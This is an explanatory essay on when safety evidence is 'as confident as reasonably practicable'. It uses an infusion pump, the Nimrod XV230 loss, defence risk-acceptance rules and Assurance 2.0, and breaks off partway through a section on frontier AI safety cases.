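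The engineers correctly judged the chance that any one check would fail, but they were wrong to dismiss each deficit by relying on the other nine checks, because the same doubt applied to those. To find the problem with the clock, engineers would have to check whether deficits are independent, as the York researchers already tell them to do for items of evidence. They could list the assumptions behind every claim and record each untested assumption as one deficit, however many claims depend on it.

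People can be a shared resource in the same way. Suppose the company accepts each of six faults in the pump because a nurse would hear an alarm and correct it. This may be reasonable for any one fault, but if a power cut triggers all six alarms at once, the nurse may not reach the dangerous one in time. The company would need evidence about what a nurse can do when several alarms sound together, which none of the six separate justifications would require.

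### A tool that no single deficit justifies

Sharing can also make it worthwhile to close deficits that a company could otherwise leave. Suppose a £48,000 static analysis tool would close 15 deficits in the pump's software, and closing each one has an expected benefit of £4,000. If the company considers only one deficit, the tool costs 12 times the benefit, so the company could refuse to buy it even with a disproportion factor of 10. The expected benefit of closing all 15 is £60,000, which makes the tool worth buying even with a factor of 1.

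| Deficits considered together | Expected benefit | Cost of tool ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,000 | 12 |
| 4 | £16,000 | 3 |
| 15 | £60,000 | 0.8 |

With a factor of 3, four deficits are enough to require the purchase. A company could therefore write 15 separate justifications, each calculated correctly, and appear to satisfy ACARP while refusing a purchase that the criterion requires.

Adding the benefits can also give the wrong answer. Suppose engineers could close 12 of the deficits by reviewing the code, at £500 each. The reviews would cost £6,000 and leave three deficits, which would bring a combined benefit of £12,000 if closed. The tool would then cost four times its remaining benefit, so the company could refuse it with a factor of 3. The company therefore has to compare complete plans, such as reviews alone, the tool alone, or both, as Menon, Bloomfield and Clement do with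 designs.

Judging deficits together requires someone who can see all of them. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement describe a military system in which one team is responsible for training and another for operations. More realistic training is more dangerous but makes operations safer. If each team must show that its own risk is ALARP and neither can see the other's, they cannot agree to accept more risk in training to reduce the overall risk.

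Suppliers who know only their own part of a pump could be in the same position. The firm that makes the clock may record the missing low-battery test as a minor deficit, while the firm that writes the software assumes the clock is accurate. Each firm can justify its own list of deficits, but only someone with both lists, and authority over both firms' work, can recognise the danger and have the clock tested.

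## Who may accept a deficit that remains

Someone has to decide whether the whole pump may go into use with the remaining deficits. ACARP gives that person a test to apply but does not specify who should decide. This matters because the person who decides may also be the one who would have to pay for further evidence.

### Six choices

The University of York guidance lists four responses to a deficit, and the 2009 Standard of Best Practice adds a fifth, ending the project. If we count monitoring in service separately, a decision-maker has six choices: get more evidence, change the design, restrict use, monitor, accept the deficit, or stop.

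Few people have the power to make all six. The firm that wrote the infusion pump's software can test the cut-off in the two untested modes. Only the pump's maker can add a mechanical valve, and only a hospital can keep the pump off wards where nobody would notice an overdose. If the decision stays with the software firm, its managers will probably compare the cost of tests with the cost of doing nothing, and may never consider the valve.

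Monitoring alone is a form of acceptance, even if it looks cautious, because patients bear the risk while the reports come in. It works best when there are signs of a problem before it causes serious harm. A hospital might notice that the pump often runs slightly fast and withdraw it before anyone is hurt, but the first sign of a faulty cut-off could be a death. The York guidance therefore pairs learning from operation with restrictions that keep the risk tolerable in the meantime.

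### How the 2009 process reaches a decision

Menon and colleagues divide the work into three strands. "Ensurance" is developing the software, "assurance" is demonstrating that it is safe, and "management" is overseeing both and deciding what to accept. The main contractor, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) or, most likely, both together may make the management decisions. That flexibility suits a standard meant for many kinds of contract, but it leaves open whose money and whose judgement are involved. Under older MOD guidance, each contract was supposed to specify how the parties would accept risks, which would at least settle the question before a dispute.

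Managers decide several times during development whether the safety argument is acceptable, for example whenever they receive a new safety case report. They compare the argument and its evidence with those from similar projects. They also take advice from technical experts, including the independent safety adviser, who reviews the project's safety work from outside the team. The experts can judge whether the evidence is technically sufficient, but Menon and colleagues think managers should make the final decision. The project must record who took part and, where appropriate, keep the supporting documents, so that others can trace the decision later.

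Developers submit the argument for this decision only if they believe they have justified the known deficits as far as possible at that stage, or that work already planned will probably justify the rest. If they think they will probably never be able to justify a deficit, they must tell management promptly, and the project enters what Menon and colleagues call the containment phase. Managers can also move the project into this phase if they find serious problems themselves.

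The containment phase is for problems that the existing plan cannot solve. People from all three strands look for a remedy, sometimes with outside help. Managers then receive a report describing the deficit and its known effects on the software and the whole system. A second report describes proposed remedies, explains how they could fit into the safety plan and compares how much assurance each would add.

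Menon and colleagues give the same four possible outcomes for both decisions, but these mean different things:

| Outcome | When managers review the argument | In the containment phase |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed without change | There is no unjustified deficit | Not available |
| Proceed with further risk management | There is an unjustified deficit, but the team knows how to justify it | Add new assurance tasks or, if that is not feasible, reduce the risk elsewhere in the system |
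| Repeat earlier steps | Only changing or repeating earlier work on the argument can deal with the deficit | Development waits until the team has reduced the deficit, which could otherwise make later work worthless |
| Terminate | Nobody has a way to reduce the deficit enough, so the project enters containment | Nobody has found a way to reduce the deficit, so managers consider changing how and where to use the software |

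Once a deficit has reached containment, managers therefore cannot accept it and carry on. A safeguard elsewhere, such as the pump's valve, requires the cooperation of outside developers and approval across the whole system. Managers also cannot skip to final acceptance, because a project can reach that phase only after they have judged the safety argument acceptable.

The process has a weak point earlier, when developers decide whether planned work is "likely" to justify a deficit. They have reasons to be optimistic, because containment brings delay and unwelcome attention. A developer who repeatedly promises tests next year can keep a deficit out of containment until the project has little time or money left to deal with it. Managers could guard against this by setting a date for each promised test and sending the deficit to containment if the test has not been done by then.

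### What the written justification must contain

The justification Menon and colleagues require should be an argument where appropriate. The Standard's catalogue of patterns includes a template for such an argument. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly explain that these patterns describe the kind of argument and claims to expect in any software safety case.

Most of what a justification must contain follows from the method in the 2010 overview, although the overview does not list it in one place. The writer must identify the missing information and the claim it affects, and explain how much the deficit could change the claimed risk position. If the deficit is in the middle band, the writer must also describe the ways to close it, what each would cost and why that cost is out of proportion to the impact. The reader also needs to know the assumptions behind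 this reasoning and whether anyone looked for evidence against it.

The justification for leaving the pump's two modes untested should include more than the tests' £60,000 cost and £7,200 expected benefit. That benefit assumes a 1% chance of a flaw, so the justification should explain why the company believes 1% and show that it would have to run the tests if the chance were 5%. It should also explain why the company rejected the valve and the option of disabling the two modes, and list any other deficits that the same tests would close. A reader could then disagree with a particular step instead of having to trust the conclusion.

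The company should also state which software version, patients and conditions of use the justification covers, and what would make it reconsider. For example, if it accepts the deficit because only adults will use the pump, its reasons no longer apply when a children's hospital orders one.

### Where the authority comes from

In British law, the duty holder is usually the first to judge whether a further measure would be grossly disproportionate. In a criminal prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act, however, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and the court decides whether they have. A signed justification is evidence for the duty holder's case but does not bind the court. It could count against the duty holder if it shows that someone knew about a cheap test and decided not to run it.

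Outside review can also go wrong. After the loss of a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, described below, the coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had made certain repairs. The leader of the later inquiry concluded that this recommendation came from a misunderstanding of ALARP. People who later review a decision may apply the test differently, which is another reason for a duty holder to write out the reasoning.

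The legal duty is about risk. In its safety standard, the UK MOD undertakes to make all "identified risks to life" ALARP and tolerable. An official can therefore declare that the known risks are low enough without separately deciding how much to trust the estimates. If doubt is part of the risk, as Bloomfield and colleagues argue, the declaration should cover it, but the standard's wording does not ensure that the official has considered it.

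In military aviation, responsibility for the safety case rests with a particular person. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* assigns it first to the senior official responsible for acquiring the aircraft. Before the aircraft enters service, responsibility for the case passes to the operating duty holder in the armed forces or, for a civilian operator, to an accountable manager. The duty holder or manager must declare that the risk to life is both ALARP and tolerable, and must report again every year. If several organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each needs its own safety case, though they can share evidence.

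The handover must happen early enough for the new owner, who will be accountable for the risk, to ask for further tests and see the results before operations begin. An owner who receives the safety case on the day the aircraft arrives can only accept the gaps, restrict flying or refuse the aircraft.

The Authority (the regulator) reviews safety case reports at several stages and formally accepts them before flying begins, but the operator still owns the safety case. To support this arrangement, the manual cites Lord Cullen's report on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, in which he wrote that a safety case is how an operator shows "to itself" that its activities are safe. If the regulator made that judgement instead, the operator might do only what the regulator asked, and the regulator would be reviewing its own decision.

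The manual treats confidence as one of five separate areas for reviewers to examine, alongside the context of use, hazard management, regulatory compliance and the organisation's safety management. Reviewers ask whether competent people gathered the evidence and whether anyone independent checked it, but the final declaration is about risk.

### More senior signatures for larger risks

In the United States armed forces, greater risks must be accepted by more senior people. MIL-STD-882E, their system safety standard, sorts risks into high, serious, medium and low. A separate Pentagon instruction determines who may accept each level, according to the description of the September 2023 version in AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*. Slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2015) quote the instruction then in force. A project's programme manager could accept medium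 and low risks. Serious risks had to be accepted by the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks by the component acquisition executive, the head of procurement for a service such as the Army.

Someone must accept each risk before it exposes people, equipment or the environment to harm. According to other slides from NDIA, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment, so one hazard may need several acceptances as a system moves from early trials to wider use. The standard, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, also requires a representative of the people who will use the equipment to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accident reports or user feedback later show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, someone must accept the revised risk.

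This arrangement has a gap when the evidence is thin. Suppose engineers rate a hazard as a medium risk, but there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is actually high. The programme manager can accept the medium risk without telling the executive who would have to sign for a high one. More tests might raise the rating and require the executive's approval, so a manager who wants to keep the project on schedule has a reason to leave the rating uncertain.

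For software, MIL-STD-882E partly closes this gap. It bases the assurance tasks a programme must complete on how critical the software is, and it treats unfinished tasks as a risk. If the tasks for the most critical software are missing or incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then document a decision either to pay for the tasks or to seek acceptance of a high risk.

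This is close to the choice that ACARP presents, and it comes with a rule about who must sign. But the required seniority depends on how critical the software is and whether the tasks are complete, not on how much doubt remains. A programme may complete every task and still leave a lot of uncertainty, perhaps because the tests covered conditions unlike those in service. None of the three systems (British law, British military aviation and US defence) has a general scale of seniority for accepting uncertainty, as distinct from risk.

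A general rule could send each decision to whoever would have to accept the largest risk that the missing evidence might plausibly conceal. In the example above, the one-in-five chance of a high risk would go to the acquisition executive. The organisation would have to choose how likely a risk must be to count as plausible, just as it has to choose the boundaries of York's three bands. A threshold of one in a thousand would send almost every hazard to the executive, who would have little time to read each of the hundreds of papers to be signed. A threshold of one in two would leave most serious doubts with the project.

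### Evidence shortfalls in Australian defence aviation

The choice of who signs matters most when a gap appears late, because by then every option has serious drawbacks. In the York doctoral thesis *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, Reinhardt (2013) examined past Australian Defence Force projects. When safety evidence fell short, some projects failed to win approval and others ran over budget and schedule. In some cases, the authorities released the aircraft to service and retained an elevated safety risk.

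In one case, Australia grounded an aircraft fleet after several flight control problems during test flying. The automatic flight control system could treat data from faulty sensors as valid and move the aircraft suddenly. The safety case relied on the pilot to overpower the system, but changes to the cockpit had limited how far the pilot could move the controls, so this might not have been possible in some conditions. Engineers had also done some of the safety analysis after the design, and used the analysis to defend the design rather than improve it.

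Part of the safety argument relied on the service history of earlier versions of the system, which had analogue controls. The new version used a digital computer, so an assessor who asked whether the old record applied to it would have found a deficit. Thomas's first condition for reusing software, that future use must resemble past use, addresses the same problem.

The second case was an upgraded flight management system, which guides an aircraft along its route. Tests found errors that could take the aircraft below a safe altitude. The project was late and over budget, which created commercial pressure to fix these errors without asking what they implied about the rest of the safety argument. Yet each error was a sign that the earlier evidence had missed something, and so a reason to have less confidence in the less thoroughly tested parts of the software.

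In both projects, Reinhardt found that the contract got in the way of a solution. If a contract does not specify what evidence the supplier must deliver, the buyer and supplier argue about who pays each time the buyer asks for more. Reinhardt thinks many of the flight control problems could have emerged earlier if the buyer had asked for suitable evidence before signing. At that stage, a supplier who wants the contract has a reason to agree, and the buyer can still choose a competitor.

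In Reinhardt's own framework, assessors sort limitations in evidence by whether they are tolerable, then work out how the intolerable ones affect the risk. The official who must accept a risk would then have some account of the uncertainty about it. Reinhardt could not try the framework on a complete project, although it helped with audits and contract evaluations on several. In the thesis, Reinhardt also identifies incentives as a major factor in whether safety standards work, which bears directly on the main objection to ACARP.

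### When the person who decides saves the money

The objection is that the party who would pay for more evidence often decides whether the cost is disproportionate, while other people bear the danger. At a 5% chance of a flaw, the pump's £60,000 tests have an expected benefit of £36,000, nearly all of it to patients. If the company expects to pay compensation for only a quarter of any harm, the tests are worth £9,000 to it. But with a disproportion factor of 3, ACARP could require it to spend up to £108,000, twelve times as much.

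A company that follows the rule must therefore act against its own financial interest, based on its own estimate. It can save £60,000 without lying by asking the more optimistic of its two engineers to write the justification.

Dividing the work between a supplier and a customer does not necessarily help, because both may want the safety case signed off. A supplier on a fixed-price contract saves money by doing fewer tests. The customer may not object, because it may also be short of time and money and may have promised its superiors that the system will be ready. The aircrew who would want more evidence take no part in the decision.

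### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. An independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's summary of the review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that the loss would not have happened if these organisations had prepared the safety case with proper care.

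BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was among them. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left this way. The project team had given the job to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports. In his lecture *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

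The project team later dealt with the remaining hazards and rated the fire hazard "tolerable", a rating that Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. In the companies' first responses to the review, BAE Systems said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said that it would learn from the report (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

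Some of the missing information would have cost very little. The Military Aviation Authority lists errors that people who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected:

| What the safety case said | What was true |
|---|---|
| The area had systems to detect and suppress a fire | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only when starting the engines | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
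| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

The last error is very large. If the safety case's figure is a rate for each aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously.

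The Nimrod is therefore not an example of ACARP failing, because nobody showed that asking a mechanic about fuel leaks would cost too much. Under the York process, an open hazard with a note recommending further work would have been an unjustified deficit, and the project could not have moved to acceptance until someone dealt with it. But the York process would have relied on the same sort of people to read the reports, and written justifications for each deficit do not help if nobody reads them. The team might have labelled the deficit "tolerable", as it did the hazard.

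The organisations all assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so scrutiny seemed unnecessary and they treated the safety case as paperwork. Like the plant owner's overconfidence, their certainty would also have made further evidence seem hardly worth obtaining.

Pressure to save money also played a part. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the Ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Haddon-Cave found that the savings programme had distracted the leaders of the Nimrod team from the safety case, though this did not excuse them. A 1998 review of the fleet had warned about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but officials dismissed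 its concerns as "crew-room level" comment.

### Review, escalation and disclosure

Independent review is the obvious answer to the objection, but the Nimrod safety case shows how it can fail. Three organisations had nominally examined it. If each had a 30% chance of missing a serious gap and they worked independently, the chance of all three missing it would be less than 3%. But if they all assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, or each relied on the others to have read the reports, that chance would stay near 30%, because they could all fail for the same reason, like the ten checks that share a clock.

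The Military Aviation Authority now looks for evidence of independent assurance when it reviews a safety case. It lets the owner decide how to arrange this, as long as commercial, peer or rank pressure does not unduly influence the reviewer. A reviewer needs more than freedom from pressure. QinetiQ had no aircraft to sell, but Haddon-Cave found that it never clarified its role and sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting. A reviewer of deficits would need a written task, time to do it, access to the evidence and the right to have an objection recorded beside the decision.

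Reviewers also need to know what to look for. In the same manual, the Authority repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers, that organisations often train people to write safety cases but not to challenge them. Spriggs (2019), in *Sufficient Assurance?*, notes that conferences on safety-critical systems had often covered how to present assurance but never how to receive it, and offers customers, regulators and independent reviewers a guide to judging whether they have been given enough assurance.

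Escalation takes the decision away from the team whose budget is at stake and gives it to a senior official who, unlike a team leader, can move money from another project. Before the Nimrod was lost, the Ministry weakened this protection by removing a senior level from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness, and the Nimrod team's leader told the inquiry of feeling "abandoned" as a result. But escalation would have helped only if someone had recognised the problem. A rule that sends serious risks upwards does not catch a fire hazard that the team has rated as tolerable. The senior officials had also been told to save money, so they were not neutral either.

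A better trigger would be a measure that a team cannot easily argue down, such as the number of open and unclassified hazards. A rule could require a senior official to agree before a project hands over a safety case with more than, say, 5% of its hazards open. This would have caught the Nimrod safety case. It would not catch a team that closed its hazards carelessly, so someone would still have to check a sample of the closed ones.

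Disclosure takes less effort than the other two and makes both more effective. If BAE Systems had put the 40% and the 30% on the first page, the customer could hardly have believed that the work was complete. Disclosure should also reach the people at risk and those who know the system best. Few staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew that the safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. Haddon-Cave recommended that the people who operate and maintain an aircraft should play a major part in writing its safety case.

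Consulting these people would supply evidence and give a voice to those who bear the danger. The US requirement for a user representative's agreement goes further, because the representative can refuse. But the representative speaks for an organisation that may want the equipment soon and may have different priorities from the crew. Patients who depend on an infusion pump usually have no representative. If the maker published a list of the deficits it has left open, with reasons, hospitals and independent engineers could at least question its judgement before someone is hurt.

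## Other rules for deciding when evidence is enough

Under ACARP, a company decides when to stop gathering evidence by weighing each deficit against the cost of closing it. It could instead agree on the required confidence in advance, based on how much harm the software could contribute to, or keep gathering evidence until no remaining doubt could change the decision to use the system. Two of the York researchers wrote a scheme with levels set in advance.

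### Four levels of confidence

Hawkins and Kelly designed their 2012 framework for defence projects in which many firms supply software for one platform, such as a ship or an aircraft. On earlier projects, suppliers had disagreed about what was acceptable and often provided too little evidence, so the company assembling the platform had to do expensive extra work to complete the safety case. Hawkins and Kelly wanted suppliers to know from the start what they would have to deliver.

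Under the framework, each way in which a supplier's software could contribute to a hazard has a level of criticality. The level depends on how severe the harm would be and how far the software would be responsible, allowing for backup from other equipment. An infusion pump's cut-off would therefore have a lower level if a mechanical valve also limited the flow. Suppliers must make the same kinds of claim at every level, but with different degrees of confidence. For the claim that the software meets its safety requirements, the levels are:

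| Level | What the supplier must do | Doubt that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Provide "absolute assurance" | None |
| High | Take all reasonably practicable steps | Some, if it is unlikely to lead to a breach of the requirement |
| Medium | Take steps | Some, if it could lead to a breach only in exceptional, defined circumstances |
| Low | Take steps | Some, if nobody would expect a breach in normal operation |

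The level also determines who checks the supplier's work. At the critical level, an independent organisation must audit how the supplier produced the evidence. At the high and medium levels, an independent department is enough, and at the low level the supplier may check its own work.

Two years after helping to write the York overview, two researchers used reasonable practicability at only the high level of four. Even there, taking every practicable step is not always enough, because the remaining doubt must also be unlikely to lead to a breach. At the critical level, a supplier cannot argue that more evidence would cost too much. At the medium and low levels, it may stop even if a further step would cost little.

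ACARP is similar in that cost matters only in the middle of its three bands. But engineers sort deficits into bands as they find them, whereas the customer can set the framework's levels before the supplier writes any code. A slight doubt about a critical function might fall in ACARP's middle band, but the framework allows no doubt about such a function. Hawkins and Kelly do not explain why they limited the phrase to one level. They probably did so because a supplier can price a fixed requirement more easily than a promise to do whatever proves practicable.

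The two lowest levels do not fit easily with British law, which requires reasonably practicable measures even against small risks. A duty holder that accepted medium-level evidence might still have to explain why it had not asked for a cheap extra test.

### Whether absolute assurance is attainable

Absolute assurance, taken literally, is unattainable, as Hawkins and Kelly's list of evidence shows. At the critical level, the supplier must be completely certain that it has considered all potentially hazardous behaviour. The evidence they list for this claim is hazard analysis, which may not be exhaustive, and field experience, which may not have exposed every dangerous failure. Using both would help, but it would not guarantee that all hazardous behaviour had been considered.

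Mathematical proof comes closer, since an engineer can prove that a program never divides by zero, whatever its inputs. But the proof depends on an accurate model of the program and its hardware, and Rushby (2020) points out in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that the proof software may be unsound. A proof also cannot show that the specification is right, so a pump proven to enforce its dose limit is still dangerous if the limit is wrong.

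Civil aviation does not rely on absolute assurance. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes how DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, sets requirements by criticality. Developers of the most critical aircraft software must meet 71 objectives, 33 of them checked by people independent of the development team. At the next level down, they must meet 69 objectives, with 21 checked independently. An assessor can check whether a developer has met these objectives, but not whether it has achieved "absolute assurance".

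Rushby also explains how such a process could justify flying. Let c be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and f the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of n flights without a failure is

c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If c is 90%, the chance of never having a failure is at least 90%, however long the fleet flies. If f is one in a million, the chance of completing the first 100,000 flights without a failure is about 99%, and those flights then provide evidence to help justify the next batch. This early experience is essential, because with c at 90%, about one aircraft type in ten would have faults. The 90% is an assumption about what certification achieves, but it is far more believable than 100%.

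The critical level therefore seems to require the supplier to use the most rigorous methods available and have an outside organisation audit them. Some doubt will remain even then, and the framework has no rule for dealing with it.

### An argument that new information would not overturn

Assurance 2.0 does have such a rule, which requires an argument to be indefeasible, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) introduced Assurance 2.0 as a more rigorous way to build assurance cases.

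Rushby illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The fact that it stopped is a defeater, because she would no longer have a reason for her belief if she learned it. Similarly, if test equipment reports every run as a pass, a pump's cut-off will pass its tests whether or not it works, so the tests are no reason to think that it does.

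An argument is indefeasible if the people making it have considered all credible objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining objection could change the decision. They can then stop gathering evidence. Under this standard, Bloomfield and Rushby allow doubts to remain if people have identified them, examined them and consciously decided how to handle them.

They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the narrower claims guarantee the broader one. Suppose a company argues that its pump is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. This step has a gap unless the company also claims that the list is complete and supports that claim with evidence about how thoroughly people searched for hazards. The extra claim lets an assessor see the doubt that remains.

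Evidence must also distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is the logarithm of

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

where P(E | C) is the chance of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true. Suppose a sound cut-off always passes a set of tests. If a faulty one would pass one time in ten, the ratio is 10 and success is informative. If a faulty one would pass nine times in ten, the ratio is only 1.1, and success tells the company almost nothing.

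### Which doubts may remain

Rushby distinguishes too little evidence from evidence with no value. If a company has run too few tests, it can run more or add another type of evidence, and then judge whether the total is enough. If it may have tested the wrong version of the software, it must find out whether it did, because otherwise none of the test results count.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, trace remaining doubts to gaps in the logic, weak evidence, or valid steps that may not apply to the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds doubts about outside conditions that developers cannot control.

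To decide whether a doubt may stay, Bloomfield and Rushby combine the chance that it is wrong to set the doubt aside with the worst possible consequences. They compare this risk with a threshold and sort doubts into four categories:

- **Significant:** the risk from one doubt is above the threshold, so the company must remove or mitigate it.
- **Minor:** one doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it, as with warnings from a code analysis tool.
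- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total.
- **Negligible:** the doubts are trivial even in large numbers, such as complaints about programming style.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment. The company therefore has to add up similar doubts, which it would not have to do if it judged deficits one at a time. There is no standard threshold, and for now Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts set one and document it. Two organisations could therefore reach different decisions about the same doubt, as they could with York's bands.

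The cost of removing a doubt does not affect whether it counts as significant or minor. Expense does not justify leaving a significant doubt in place, and a minor doubt may remain even if it would be cheap to remove. Cost matters earlier, when people choose the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain that this threshold balances cost against confidence and that people often set it informally.

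Cost also affects how much evidence a less critical system needs. The argument must be logically sound for every system, but the company may use weaker evidence where less is at stake. For example, it might replace a code analysis tool with human inspection, and would then have to show that the inspectors are effective rather than that the tool is sound.

### One deficit under three rules

The infusion pump's two untested modes show how the verdicts differ. As before, suppose the tests would reveal 90% of flaws, a flaw would cause an expected loss of £800,000, and the disproportion factor is 3. Suppose also that the deficit falls in York's middle band and that, for Assurance 2.0, the worst outcome is one death, valued at £2.5 million, and the threshold is £10,000. All these figures are invented except the value for a death.

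| Chance of a flaw | Cost of tests | ACARP | Framework, critical level | Framework, low level | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £60,000 | May leave | Must close | May leave | Must close |
| 1% | £500 | Must close | Must close | May leave | Must close |
| 0.1% | £60,000 | May leave | Must close | May leave | May leave |
| 0.1% | £500 | Must close | Must close | May leave | May leave |

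Under the 2012 framework, the verdict depends only on the level. At the high level, the verdict would match ACARP's if the customer used the same disproportion factor and accepted that a 1% chance of a flaw made a breach unlikely. Under Assurance 2.0, the verdict depends on the risk, which is £25,000 if the chance of a flaw is 1% and £2,500 if it is 0.1%. Under ACARP, the verdict in all four cases depends on the cost of the tests, though a higher chance of a flaw could also change it.

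In the first row, ACARP allows the company to sell a pump with a 1% chance of a potentially fatal flaw because testing is expensive. Under Assurance 2.0, the company would have to test the modes, disable them or add protection. In the last row, Assurance 2.0 allows the company to skip a £500 test that would prevent an expected £720 of harm, which would be hard to explain to a patient, and perhaps to a court.

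The company could not keep using this permission, however. Three doubts of £2,500 each would stay below the £10,000 threshold, but a fourth would reach it. If the threshold were £30,000, the company could leave the deficit in all four rows.

At the critical level, successful tests of the two modes would not be enough either. Hawkins and Kelly note that test cases may not trigger every possible output, so the company would need other evidence, such as a mathematical analysis of the code.

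### Predictability, rigour and fit

With fixed levels, a supplier knows the required standard before signing the contract, which avoids the disputes over late requests for evidence that Reinhardt found in Australian projects. But the same level can require a nearly worthless test in one case and fail to require a cheap, valuable one in another. Hawkins and Kelly can reply that they set the level according to the hazards of a particular platform and let suppliers choose the type of evidence that meets it. For example, a supplier can reuse software developed under another standard and fill the gaps in its evidence. This freedom does not help suppliers decide whether the next piece of evidence is worth its cost.

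The strength of Assurance 2.0 is that it requires authors to expose gaps they might otherwise overlook. Critics say the search for defeaters could be expensive and endless, especially if reviewers keep raising trivial objections. Rushby replies that a well-developed case already answers most objections, so reviewers can quickly dismiss those that add nothing new.

Another objection is that nobody can anticipate every unknown danger. Rushby answers that the standard is valuable because it is demanding, requiring authors to give evidence that their search was good enough. This is a convincing reason to look for gaps, but a careful team can still miss a hazard nobody has imagined. Bloomfield and Rushby add a check by asking assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement" that explains their decision, including how they explored doubts and what evidence could have disproved the case.

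Under ACARP, the evidence required depends on the system. The company spends money where it expects to prevent the most harm, and has no excuse for skipping a cheap, useful test. But a supplier cannot price the work in advance if engineers will discover the deficits later, and the verdict may depend on the probability of a flaw, which nobody knows. Menon and colleagues answer that engineers can often judge without figures and must justify every deficit they leave, so that others can challenge them. Under the high level of the 2012 framework, the customer can also decide in the contract which functions allow cost as a reason to stop gathering evidence, so the supplier cannot raise cost for the first time when a particular test becomes inconvenient.

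## Applying the criterion to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Several companies that build them, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have written safety cases into their safety policies. It is not clear that any AI developer, regulator or researcher applies ACARP by name.

ALARP is more visible in the field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends it for frontier AI safety cases. All three authors work at the University of York, where Menon and colleagues developed their version of ACARP, but the paper does not mention that criterion.

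Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI developers write safety cases too late. A developer trains a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards early, reduce the risk at each stage and record what they did about the remaining risk. A "risk owner", the paper's term for the duty holder, then accepts that risk or spends more on reducing it.

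### When the loss has no limit

A risk assessment combines the probability of harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if there were even a negligible chance of a model causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this difficulty, because a risk owner may deploy a system once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

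The arithmetic does not support them. Under the formula for the infusion pump, a company may refuse to obtain evidence only if the cost divided by the expected benefit, p × d × L, exceeds the disproportion factor. As the loss L grows without limit, this ratio falls towards zero for any finite cost. With an unlimited loss, the company could never refuse a test that had any chance of finding the flaw, even one that cost £1 billion and had a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. It would have to keep paying for such tests and would never finish.

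An infinite loss also makes it impossible to choose between tests. A test that finds half of all flaws and a test that finds one in a million both have an infinite expected benefit. A developer could also argue that delay carries a tiny chance of catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful competitor would get ahead. Delaying and not delaying would then both have an infinite expected loss, so the two could not be compared.

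The company can still compare probabilities. If every flaw would lead to the same catastrophe, it can spend its budget on whatever reduces the chance of that catastrophe most. But to decide when to stop, it needs either a finite estimate of the loss or a limit on doubt that applies whatever the cost, such as York's band of intolerable deficits.

### Putting a figure on catastrophe

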